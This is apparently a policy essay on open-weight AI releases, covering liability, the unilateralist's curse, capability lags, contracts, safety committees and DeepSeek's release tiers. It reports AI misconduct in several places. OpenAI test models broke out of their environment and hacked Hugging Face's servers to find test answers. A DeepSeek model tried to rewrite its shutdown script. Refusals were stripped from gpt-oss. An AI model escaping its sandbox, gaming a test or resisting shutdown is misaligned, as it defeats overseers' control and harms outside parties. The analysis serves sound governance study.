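Suppose the developer in Case A bears a tenth of the harm. After subtracting 20 from its profit of 50, it expects to gain 30, so it publishes, although society loses 50. If it bore a quarter of the harm, it would break even. With any larger share, it would lose money by publishing and would keep the weights closed. Stronger liability could have this effect by raising χ.

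The developer in Case B withholds the weights at every value of χ. Publishing would lose it 30 even if it bore none of the harm, and it would lose more as its share of the harm rose. Society misses a gain of 70. Making developers pay for harm therefore corrects only the first mistake.

It can even cause the second mistake where there was none. If the benefit to others in Case A were 180 instead of 100, society would gain 30 from publication. The developer would publish at χ = 0.1 but withhold at χ = 1, because it would then be paying for all the harm while receiving only a small part of the benefit.

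To publish, a developer in Case B would need some share of what other people gain. At χ = 0.1, a payment of slightly more than 35 from a government or a charity would make publication worthwhile. Even at χ = 1, slightly more than 80 would be enough, and the public would receive benefits worth 150. Outside an invented example, however, nobody knows these numbers, and a developer hoping for a payment would have reason to exaggerate both its losses and the public's gains.

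### GLM 5.2 at Hugging Face

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real example of a benefit to an outsider. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Automated monitoring detected the activity, and the company's staff then had to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

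Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the attack first tried leading models hosted by other companies. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but CBS News identifies Claude Opus and Claude Fable as examples.

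The staff then downloaded GLM 5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers. With its help they worked out the order of events, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours with AI instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and the attack data inside the company.

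A developer's profit doesn't include this kind of benefit. Hugging Face used its own machines, so Z.ai presumably gained nothing from the work except some good publicity. If Z.ai had sold GLM 5.2 only as a hosted service with similar safeguards, it might have made more money, but the model might have been less helpful.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models had let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission" (*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026). He argued that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them. Forlini notes that Delangue's business depends on open models. His account of the blocked requests is still credible because it describes a specific practical problem, which Hugging Face said it was reporting to the providers.

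On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse requests. They broke out of the test environment to look for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack, because OpenAI itself was running the models, but publishing the weights would not have prevented it either.

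One incident cannot establish how often hosted models block legitimate security work. Commey points out that nobody ran the same investigation with different models under matched conditions, so GLM 5.2's own contribution is unknown. Hugging Face is also unusual in employing AI specialists and owning suitable hardware, whereas a town council under attack might have neither.

The incident is also not evidence of how much harm open weights cause or how much safeguards prevent. The safeguards that hindered Hugging Face may have stopped real attackers in the same week, and criminals can download GLM 5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, concluded from the case that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese models perform without difficulty. That would follow only if the limits prevented little misuse, which the case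 does not show. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The case also does not prove that defenders need weights that everyone can download. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams more access to its models. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have been able to use a hosted model for the analysis, although it would have had to send the attack data to an outside company. Commey suggests that a security team could instead keep a tested model on its own computers without the developer publishing it. The team could then investigate an attack in private.

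## Does one developer's restraint matter when others can publish?

A developer's rights cover only its own model, so property rights can contain a dangerous ability only as long as every developer whose model has that ability declines to publish the model. One company's restraint can still delay the spread, but how long depends mainly on how many others could publish and how soon they catch up.

### The unilateralist's curse

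*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which several people can each decide alone whether to take an action that affects everybody. If the action is harmful, one person's misjudgment is enough to cause the harm, and the chance of this rises with the number of people who can act. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

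Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Their restraint kept it secret only until someone else worked it out. Staff at the *Progressive* magazine did so and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong. They are more confident that Thomas Austin was wrong to bring a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, as many other landowners could have done. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

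If each of n developers decides independently and has a probability p of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that all of them decline is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table starts from an invented p of 10% and shows two ways of reducing the danger.

| Developers able to publish | Each has a 10% chance | One certainly declines, the rest stay at 10% | Each has a 5% chance |
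|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 40% |

If only two developers can publish, a firm refusal by one roughly halves the chance that anyone publishes. If ten can, one refusal lowers that chance by only four percentage points, while all ten becoming modestly more cautious lowers it by 25.

This can happen even if nobody is reckless or selfish. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants what is best for society, but each person estimates an action's value with some random error. If the true value is below zero by as much as a typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16% chance of thinking the action beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, even if the group's average estimate is accurate. Commercial motives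 could make a real developer more or less likely to publish than the model assumes.

The curse applies only to releases that do more harm than good. If a release would be beneficial, it helps to have many developers who could make it, because one of them will probably publish even if the others are too cautious.

### When developers do not decide independently

Developers read the same research, use many of the same tests and watch one another's releases, so their judgements are partly correlated. Suppose ten developers all rely on one safety test. In one case out of five, the test makes a dangerous model look fairly safe, and each developer then has an independent 50% chance of publishing. In the other cases nobody publishes. Each developer has a 10% chance of publishing overall, but the chance that at least one publishes is about 20%, compared with 65% if their decisions were fully independent.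 If all ten always made the same decision, that chance would be 10%.

Correlation therefore makes the simple formula too pessimistic. It also makes agreement among developers less reassuring, because ten companies that trust the same flawed test provide little more evidence than one.

A developer may also publish in imitation of a rival. For example, OpenAI announced its plan for an open model after DeepSeek's success. Such a developer does not change the chance of a first release, but it may add to the harm by publishing a better or cheaper model.

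Shared rules can reduce the danger much further. If five developers agreed to publish only when a majority favoured it, and each independently had a 10% chance of favouring it, the chance of publication would fall from 41% to less than 1%. The agreement would work only if it bound the developer that most wanted to publish. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with five nations that can each alter the climate. One of them wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

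They also question whether only those able to act should vote. People who thought a project too dangerous may have stopped working towards it, so a vote among those who continued would favour going ahead. A vote among companies with dangerous models would likewise exclude researchers who had refused to build one and everyone whom misuse might harm.

A developer can make some allowance for the unilateralist's curse without any agreement with other developers. Before publishing, it can ask what it would conclude if every other developer with a similar model had judged the release harmful. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where a typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, a lone decision-maker should act whenever its estimate is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, only if it is at least 1. This approach helps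 only if the developers care about the common good and most of them make the same allowance.

National laws could bind companies that would not restrain themselves. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that, without international rules, governments would face the same problem, since the country that views an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

The main objection to this kind of restraint comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether more conformity would have improved the past. But they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. A critical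 essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, stresses their concession.

The reply seems fairly strong for AI. Developers face no general pressure to keep weights secret, and several large companies have gained customers and influence by publishing theirs. The companies that decide whether to publish are therefore unlikely to defer too much.

### How far behind are open weights?

Recent measurements suggest that one company's restraint can usually contain an ability only for months. It could do so for years if no other developer were close to building an equivalent model.

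In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

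The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that normally take deep expertise in computer security. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month figure comes from longer exercises in which a model attacks a simulated network by itself. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the longer exercises weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

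The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and comparable overall to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025.

The research organization Epoch AI measures AI models' general ability with an index that combines many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked back for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

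Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open-weight models were not catching up in general ability. It is also unclear whether they are still catching up in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, though it used different tests from AISI's.

Withholding a model's weights has less effect when another developer has published a comparable model, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. DeepSeek released the reasoning model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use and modification, so cloud companies could offer it without DeepSeek's involvement, as Inc. Russia notes. On Epoch AI's index, the May 2025 version scored 142.2, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released as a closed model three months earlier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose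 weights were published that August, scored 140.8. Withholding it would have kept little general ability from people who could already download R1.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a more recent but incomplete substitute. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested it together and found it better at hacking than any earlier open-weight model, though far behind the leading American models. One test measured how far a model could get towards a working attack, using 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it could carry out.

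### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

The four-to-seven-month lag is the time between the releases of models with similar test scores. Criminals could wait much less or much more time than that for a new hacking ability.

It could be shorter because many attacks do not need the most capable model. When programmers fix a flaw in Firefox, the correction can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with that model only has to attack before users update, and gains nothing by waiting for a better model. Some attackers may also avoid waiting for an open model by stealing a closed one or bypassing its safeguards.

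The wait could be longer because a similar score does not guarantee similar success against a real target. AISI's simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real attacker also has to obtain suitable computers and build software around the model. This is a serious obstacle for a model as large as Kimi K3, unless a cloud company will rent out the model without vetting the customer.

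These measurements are uncertain. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have optimized them for. Developers of closed models also do not always release their best ones, so the real frontier may be further ahead. AISI, on the other hand, may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

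A lag measured in the past is also a poor forecast of future lags. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The result also can't be applied to biology, where a gap of the same size in test scores might matter more or less.

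Keeping Mythos closed still withheld some hacking capability from attackers. They could download a model similar to the best closed ones of February, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, went further than this evidence supports when he argued in June that open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos "moot" (Uren 2026). He wrote this before AISI published its results.

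### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Developers often defend a release by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what existing models pose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The comparison is sensible. If an equivalent model is already public, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits.

But small increases can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a public model scores 100 on some measure of risk, and developers agree that a 5% increase is too small to matter. The first new release scores 105, the second 110.25, and the tenth about 163. Each release passes the marginal-risk test, although the same developers might have rejected a 63% increase in a single step.

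Just two competitors can produce this result if they take turns, each citing the other's latest model. DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026, reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), likewise applies its lightest conditions to models weaker than the best existing open ones.

The danger may also increase unevenly. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through the first 11 steps of AISI's 32-step attack and then stalled. A slightly better model might stall there too, or it might get past the obstacle and complete many more steps. Ten small improvements in a test score could therefore make almost no practical difference, or just one could turn a failed attack into a successful one.

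A fixed limit would prevent the gradual increase. If developers agreed never to exceed the original score by more than 30%, the first five releases would pass, with the fifth scoring about 128, and the sixth would fail, at 134. The baseline in Meta's 2026 framework, which leaves out general-purpose AI, is a step toward such a limit.

Defenders of open release can reasonably reply that by the time the sixth developer decides, models that score 128 are already public, and its refusal cannot remove them. Refusing prevents only a 5% increase, and only until somebody else publishes. People who would have used the model for research or defence go without it or turn to a competitor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, makes a similar argument about countries. Most capable open-weight models are already Chinese, so he expects that an American withdrawal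 would leave the world with those models and fewer safe alternatives. He wants the United States to develop open-weight models with better safeguards, though nobody has yet shown that such safeguards can survive determined retraining.

Both the reply about the sixth developer taken alone and the arithmetic about the series are right. A limit on the total works only if it applies to every developer who could take the next step, and no single company can arrange that. But a company can check whether the public models are equivalent to its own.

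That check includes cost. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack exercise cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed less well. A new model that only matched the abilities of existing ones could still add considerable risk if it made an attack much cheaper or ran on a laptop instead of 64 specialized chips.

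The defenders' reply is also of little use to the company with the most capable model, because no equivalent is public. If that company published its weights, everyone would immediately gain an ability they might otherwise have waited months for. Its restraint matters more than that of a developer whose model is only slightly better than what people can already download.

### What restraint can still buy

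One developer's restraint mostly gains time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A software company with such access could find and fix flaws in its own code before an equally capable model becomes available without safeguards. The developer also gains time for testing.

Withholding weights may give defenders very little time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026, that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks may be enough to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but not for most organizations to replace old equipment or train staff.

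Delay does not help all defenders equally, and it can favour attackers if they find substitutes faster, as in Commey's model. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

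Both could be right about different defenders. A cloud company that builds a better filter can protect all its customers within days. A hospital that runs its own outdated systems has to install each fix itself, and may have to keep a machine in use while patients depend on it. A delay of several months helps the hospital only if someone with access to the closed model finds the flaws in the hospital's systems, and someone else has the time and money to fix them.

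## Can liability, contracts or promises limit the owner's choice?

A developer that is legally free to publish its weights may still decide not to because it fears lawsuits from victims of misuse, has promised a business partner to keep the weights closed, or has a safety policy that rules out the release. These limits can prevent some dangerous releases, but none gives the people at risk a dependable way to stop one in advance.

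### Suing the publisher for negligence

Suppose a criminal gang downloads an open-weight model, retrains it to write attack software and uses that software to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because her doctors cannot see her records. Her family cannot bring the gang to court because it is abroad, so they sue the company that published the weights.

In an American negligence suit, the family would have to prove that the company owed the patient a duty of reasonable care, that it failed in that duty, and that the failure caused her death. The company would probably dispute the duty, since people do not normally have to protect strangers from criminals. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a crime by someone else does not excuse a careless person if the conduct was careless because that crime was likely.

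The company could also deny that it was careless. Nobel and colleagues expect developers to argue that nobody can build permanent safeguards into a file that users are free to modify, so leaving them out cannot be a failure of reasonable care. They suggest a court could answer that the release itself was unreasonable, particularly if the developer knew it could not control misuse or reverse the consequences. That seems right in principle, because a company that cannot make a release safe can usually withhold the model. But a court would also have to weigh what other people gain from open weights, which is much harder to judge than whether a driver was speeding.

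Either side in a lawsuit could use the company's own safety tests as evidence. A study like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning experiment would help show that the company took care, but an alarming result would show that it knew of the danger. Nobel and colleagues warn that published records can show a plaintiff's lawyers how to build their case, so the fear of lawsuits may lead developers to disclose less. It could also lead less scrupulous developers to test less.

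Many victims of an attack would have no negligence claim. American courts generally refuse to award damages for purely financial loss, so a shop that lost a day's sales because an attack stopped card payments would probably recover nothing.

### Linking the harm to one model

The family would have to show that the patient would probably have lived if the company had kept its weights secret. If the gang could have downloaded an equally capable model elsewhere, the company could argue that its release made no difference. Developers also justify publishing by arguing that a release adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what available models already pose. This argument is weakest for the first company to release a model with a dangerous ability, so that company would be the most exposed to liability.

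It might also be impossible to prove which model the gang used. An attack leaves behind malicious code and log entries, which seldom identify the model that helped write the code. Tse and colleagues describe techniques that could help, such as watermarking a model's output and tracing a modified model to its original, but they note that people can defeat these techniques with some effort.

American courts have occasionally relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not identify who had made it. The California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. But the manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do, and nobody knows what share of misuse involves each one.

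The gang's crime also raises the question of how closely the law should connect the publisher to the death. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A company that releases a general-purpose model does not intend criminals to use it, even if it knows that some will.

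The family might have a better claim against a cloud company if the gang had rented its computers to run the model. Nobel and colleagues think the causal link is stronger for cloud providers than for distributors of software, because cloud providers can often monitor what customers do and intervene. The company might claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content, but courts have not settled whether it applies.

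Nobel and colleagues also discuss placing more responsibility on businesses that use open models. A clinic, for example, might have to read a model's documentation and check for known flaws before using it on patients. This could prevent accidents, but it would not contain dangerous abilities, because a criminal gang has no intention of using the model carefully.

### Is a file of weights a product?

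Product liability would let the family focus on the model rather than the company's conduct. American courts often require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The family might argue that the company could have removed hazardous material from the training data, which Bengio and colleagues considered the most promising defence against harmful retraining. The company would reply that the gang altered the model after its release, but that argument is weaker if the company could foresee the alteration, as it could after people had removed the refusals from gpt-oss.

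Before product liability could apply, a court would have to accept that weights are a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a reference book, and the Ninth Circuit held that product liability did not cover the ideas in the book. The court suggested that software might be different. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product-liability claims against a chatbot company over her son's suicide, but only for defects in the app. The company ran the chatbot as a service, so the decision does not establish that someone who only publishes weights is liable for what others do with them.

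The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It also removes some of the family's difficulties. A court can presume causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability because a third party contributed to the harm.

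The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exclusion would probably cover a volunteer who publishes a model, but it may not cover a company that gives its weights away to attract customers, especially if its licence is too restrictive to count as open source. The claimant would still have to show that the model was defective, and a product is not defective merely because criminals can misuse it.

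In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described it as unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications made after a model's release. California's legislature had tried to clarify this with a bill, SB 1047. According to Nobel and colleagues, the bill would have made developers of the most advanced models liable for foreseeable harm if they failed to take adequate steps against misuse, with no exemption for open models. Critics objected that it would discourage open releases, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

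### What a licence can disclaim

Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT supply a work "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. A business that accepts such a licence and loses money when the model malfunctions would therefore find it hard to sue the developer.

The dead patient never downloaded the model or accepted its licence. A contract can take away only the rights of people who agree to it, so the disclaimer would not defeat her family's claim. The hospital's position would be less certain if it had downloaded the model for its own work, because a court would have to decide whether the disclaimer covered an attack by somebody else.

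Meta's Llama licence also makes users promise to compensate Meta if a third party sues Meta over their use. A company that builds a product on Llama might have to pay. A criminal gang would owe the same compensation, but Meta would have to find the gang to collect it. The promise does not reduce what Meta might owe the victim in either case.

### Harm larger than the company

Even if victims were certain to win in court, a developer would not pay for all the harm from a catastrophe whose damages exceeded its assets. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $2 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but bankruptcy limits the company's own expected loss to $2 million. If it expected to earn $10 million from the release, it would have a financial reason to publish.

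In Commey's terms, this company can bear no more than 1% of the harm, however strict the liability rule is. Liability would influence Meta more than a start-up, because Meta has far more to lose. Insurance could make more money available to victims, but a company with few assets has little reason to buy enough voluntarily. Small open-source projects also have few assets, and Nobel and colleagues point out that most have no insurance, so the cost of defending even a weak lawsuit could close them down.

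A foreign developer may be even harder to reach. An American family that won a judgment against a Chinese company with no property in the United States would probably have to ask a Chinese court to enforce it.

Unlike trade-secret law, liability is something a victim can enforce without the developer's permission. Liability affects the decision to release only if the developer expects to lose in court and to still have assets to lose. The lawsuit normally comes after the harm, when anyone may have a copy of the weights. Stronger liability would also not encourage a developer to release a useful model that it keeps closed for profit.

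### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

A contract can restrict publication before anyone is hurt. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a new agreement that allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models meeting "requisite capability criteria". The announcement did not define the criteria or specify whether they capped an open model's capabilities. But the permission implies that OpenAI was not free to publish whatever it liked.

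Microsoft had commercial reasons to want such a restriction. It held about 27% of OpenAI, had rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and sold access to the models through its Azure cloud service. Once OpenAI publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can offer that model. Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing, offered gpt-oss to its customers from the day OpenAI released it.

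If the criteria exclude OpenAI's most capable models, they protect the public as well as Microsoft's sales. But they might also block a harmless model because it is too commercially valuable, and if they measure only general ability, they might allow a model that is especially good at something dangerous.

Microsoft is in the position of Y in Hohfeld's example, where X has promised Y never to eat X's own salad. Microsoft could sue for damages if OpenAI broke the agreement, or ask a court to stop the release if it learned of the plan early enough. It could also agree to the release, perhaps in return for money or because free weights would hurt a shared competitor.

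A hospital could not object to that bargain. American law lets outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit them, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Microsoft and OpenAI wanted to give the public a right to keep models closed.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a purpose closer to public protection. In September 2024, OpenAI made it an independent board committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, with authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That authority therefore covers open-weight releases as well as hosted products.

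When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee remained part of the non-profit foundation that controls the company. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the reorganization and listed these powers among the commitments behind her decision not to object.

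This is a stronger check than Microsoft's contract in one respect. The commitments require directors to consider OpenAI's mission, rather than shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee can also act before publication, without having to prove to a court that anyone will suffer harm.

Its independence is limited because its members are directors of the non-profit and depend on OpenAI's staff for much of what they know about a model. They can stop a release, but they have no duty to outsiders to do so. If they approved a dangerous model after an honest review, the family in the earlier example could not ask a court to overrule them.

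The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object if OpenAI abolished the committee or ignored its orders, because they supervise charities and obtained commitments from OpenAI during the reorganization. It is much less clear whether they could challenge the committee's judgement about a particular model. The arrangement binds only OpenAI, so it would not affect a release by Meta or DeepSeek.

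### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3, 2026. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions for releasing its most capable models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) stresses that DeepSeek did not announce that it would close any particular model.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek assesses each area separately, because a model with mediocre overall scores might still be unusually good at hacking. It places the model in one of three tiers for each area. The table is based on 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and ChinaTechNews (2026), *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*.

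| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

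DeepSeek's red lines mark risks it considers unacceptable. An L3 model's remaining risk must be below them by a safety margin, so a model that only just avoided a red line would not qualify. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

Permission to offer a model on DeepSeek's website does not include permission to publish its weights. The company must test every candidate for open-weight release without the filters it uses on its own service. ChinaTechNews reports that, in a recent test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them.

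A model could fall from L2 to L1 just because a competitor had published something stronger. DeepSeek tries to allow for this by recording a model's cumulative as well as marginal contribution to risk. The L3 condition also demands more than a comparison with rivals, because even a model that adds little to existing risks must stay clear of the red lines.

The committee that applies these rules has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, law and product. DeepSeek can invite outside experts, and it separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. This separation should make it harder for a team with a deadline to approve its own work. But all the voting members may be employees of DeepSeek, which wants to publish.

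Outsiders will also struggle to tell whether DeepSeek has followed the policy. DeepSeek promises to summarize its test results and explain its decision when it releases a model. However, ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a safety margin. Readers of the summary could therefore learn that DeepSeek had found a margin, but not how large it was.

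The policy still improves on common practice. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety-test results for only 3.6% of them. Because of the policy, critics now know what to ask DeepSeek for before its next major release.

### A voluntary standard for open weights

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework for any developer of advanced open-weight models. It sorts releases into three zones: green, where the developer can publish with basic precautions; yellow, where it should restrict or stage the release; and red, where it should suspend the release.

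DeepSeek's tiers start from how a model compares with others, whereas these zones depend on the risk that remains after safeguards. Tse and colleagues estimate that risk from the setting where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could help them do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model could therefore become acceptable after hospitals improved their defences, even if its abilities did not change.

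The framework judges a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced person could produce by training it further. A developer should therefore set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for a closed service, and retest the model after any material change, such as new training data or new tools. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed more justification for applying its old study to gpt-oss-safeguard, since it had trained the models further.

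For releases in the yellow zone, Tse and colleagues recommend intermediate steps such as access for approved researchers. Their example is Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access through its service, and finally it published the weights. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only that others strengthen their defences.

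Unlike DeepSeek's policy, the framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but a developer could satisfy one set of rules while omitting tests that the other requires.

The framework is voluntary, and the people who wrote it cannot punish a company that ignores it. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a 2025 document from a national standards committee, is also non-binding (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It responds to the spread of open models and, according to Tse and colleagues, asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell people about the risks of the models they download.

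### When a promise has legal force

Companies can rewrite their own policies. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. DeepSeek plans to review its policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. Regular reviews are sensible when the technology changes quickly, but they also give the company opportunities to loosen the policy's conditions.

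In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. 刘 also reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. A company can therefore accept a costly delay for safety without a legal order, but it can also decide that the next one would be too expensive.

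A public promise may have some legal effect while it lasts. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, so a developer that advertised a strict release policy while secretly ignoring it would risk enforcement. It could avoid much of that risk by announcing a weaker policy before releasing the weights.

Voluntary standards could also help the family in its negligence suit. If most developers tested their models without safeguards before publishing them, a company that skipped the test would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. A company that followed common practice could still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have received weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied such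 radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a reasonable precaution.

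## Which public laws already reach a decision to publish?

A company that fears no lawsuit, has signed no restrictive contract and is willing to change its own policy can publish dangerous weights unless a public law stops it, and few existing laws could. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the clearest power to intervene, though mostly after a release. American export rules have focused on weights that companies keep secret, and American state laws require developers to disclose and report but not to get permission.

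### The 2025 export control on model weights

American export rules cover software and technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's export office can require a licence before a company sends them abroad or, in some cases, shows them to a foreigner in the United States.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied these rules to advanced model weights by adding ECCN 4E091 to the list of controlled items. A developer would need a licence to export a closed model's weights if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computational operations, a number the bureau used as a rough measure of ability. The bureau would normally refuse licences for most countries outside a group of 18 close partners. It explained that a terrorist organization that obtained such weights even once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

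A note to the entry excluded weights that were "published" as defined in section 734.7(a) of the export regulations, even though a terrorist could download those too. Under that definition, software or technology is published once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on an open website.

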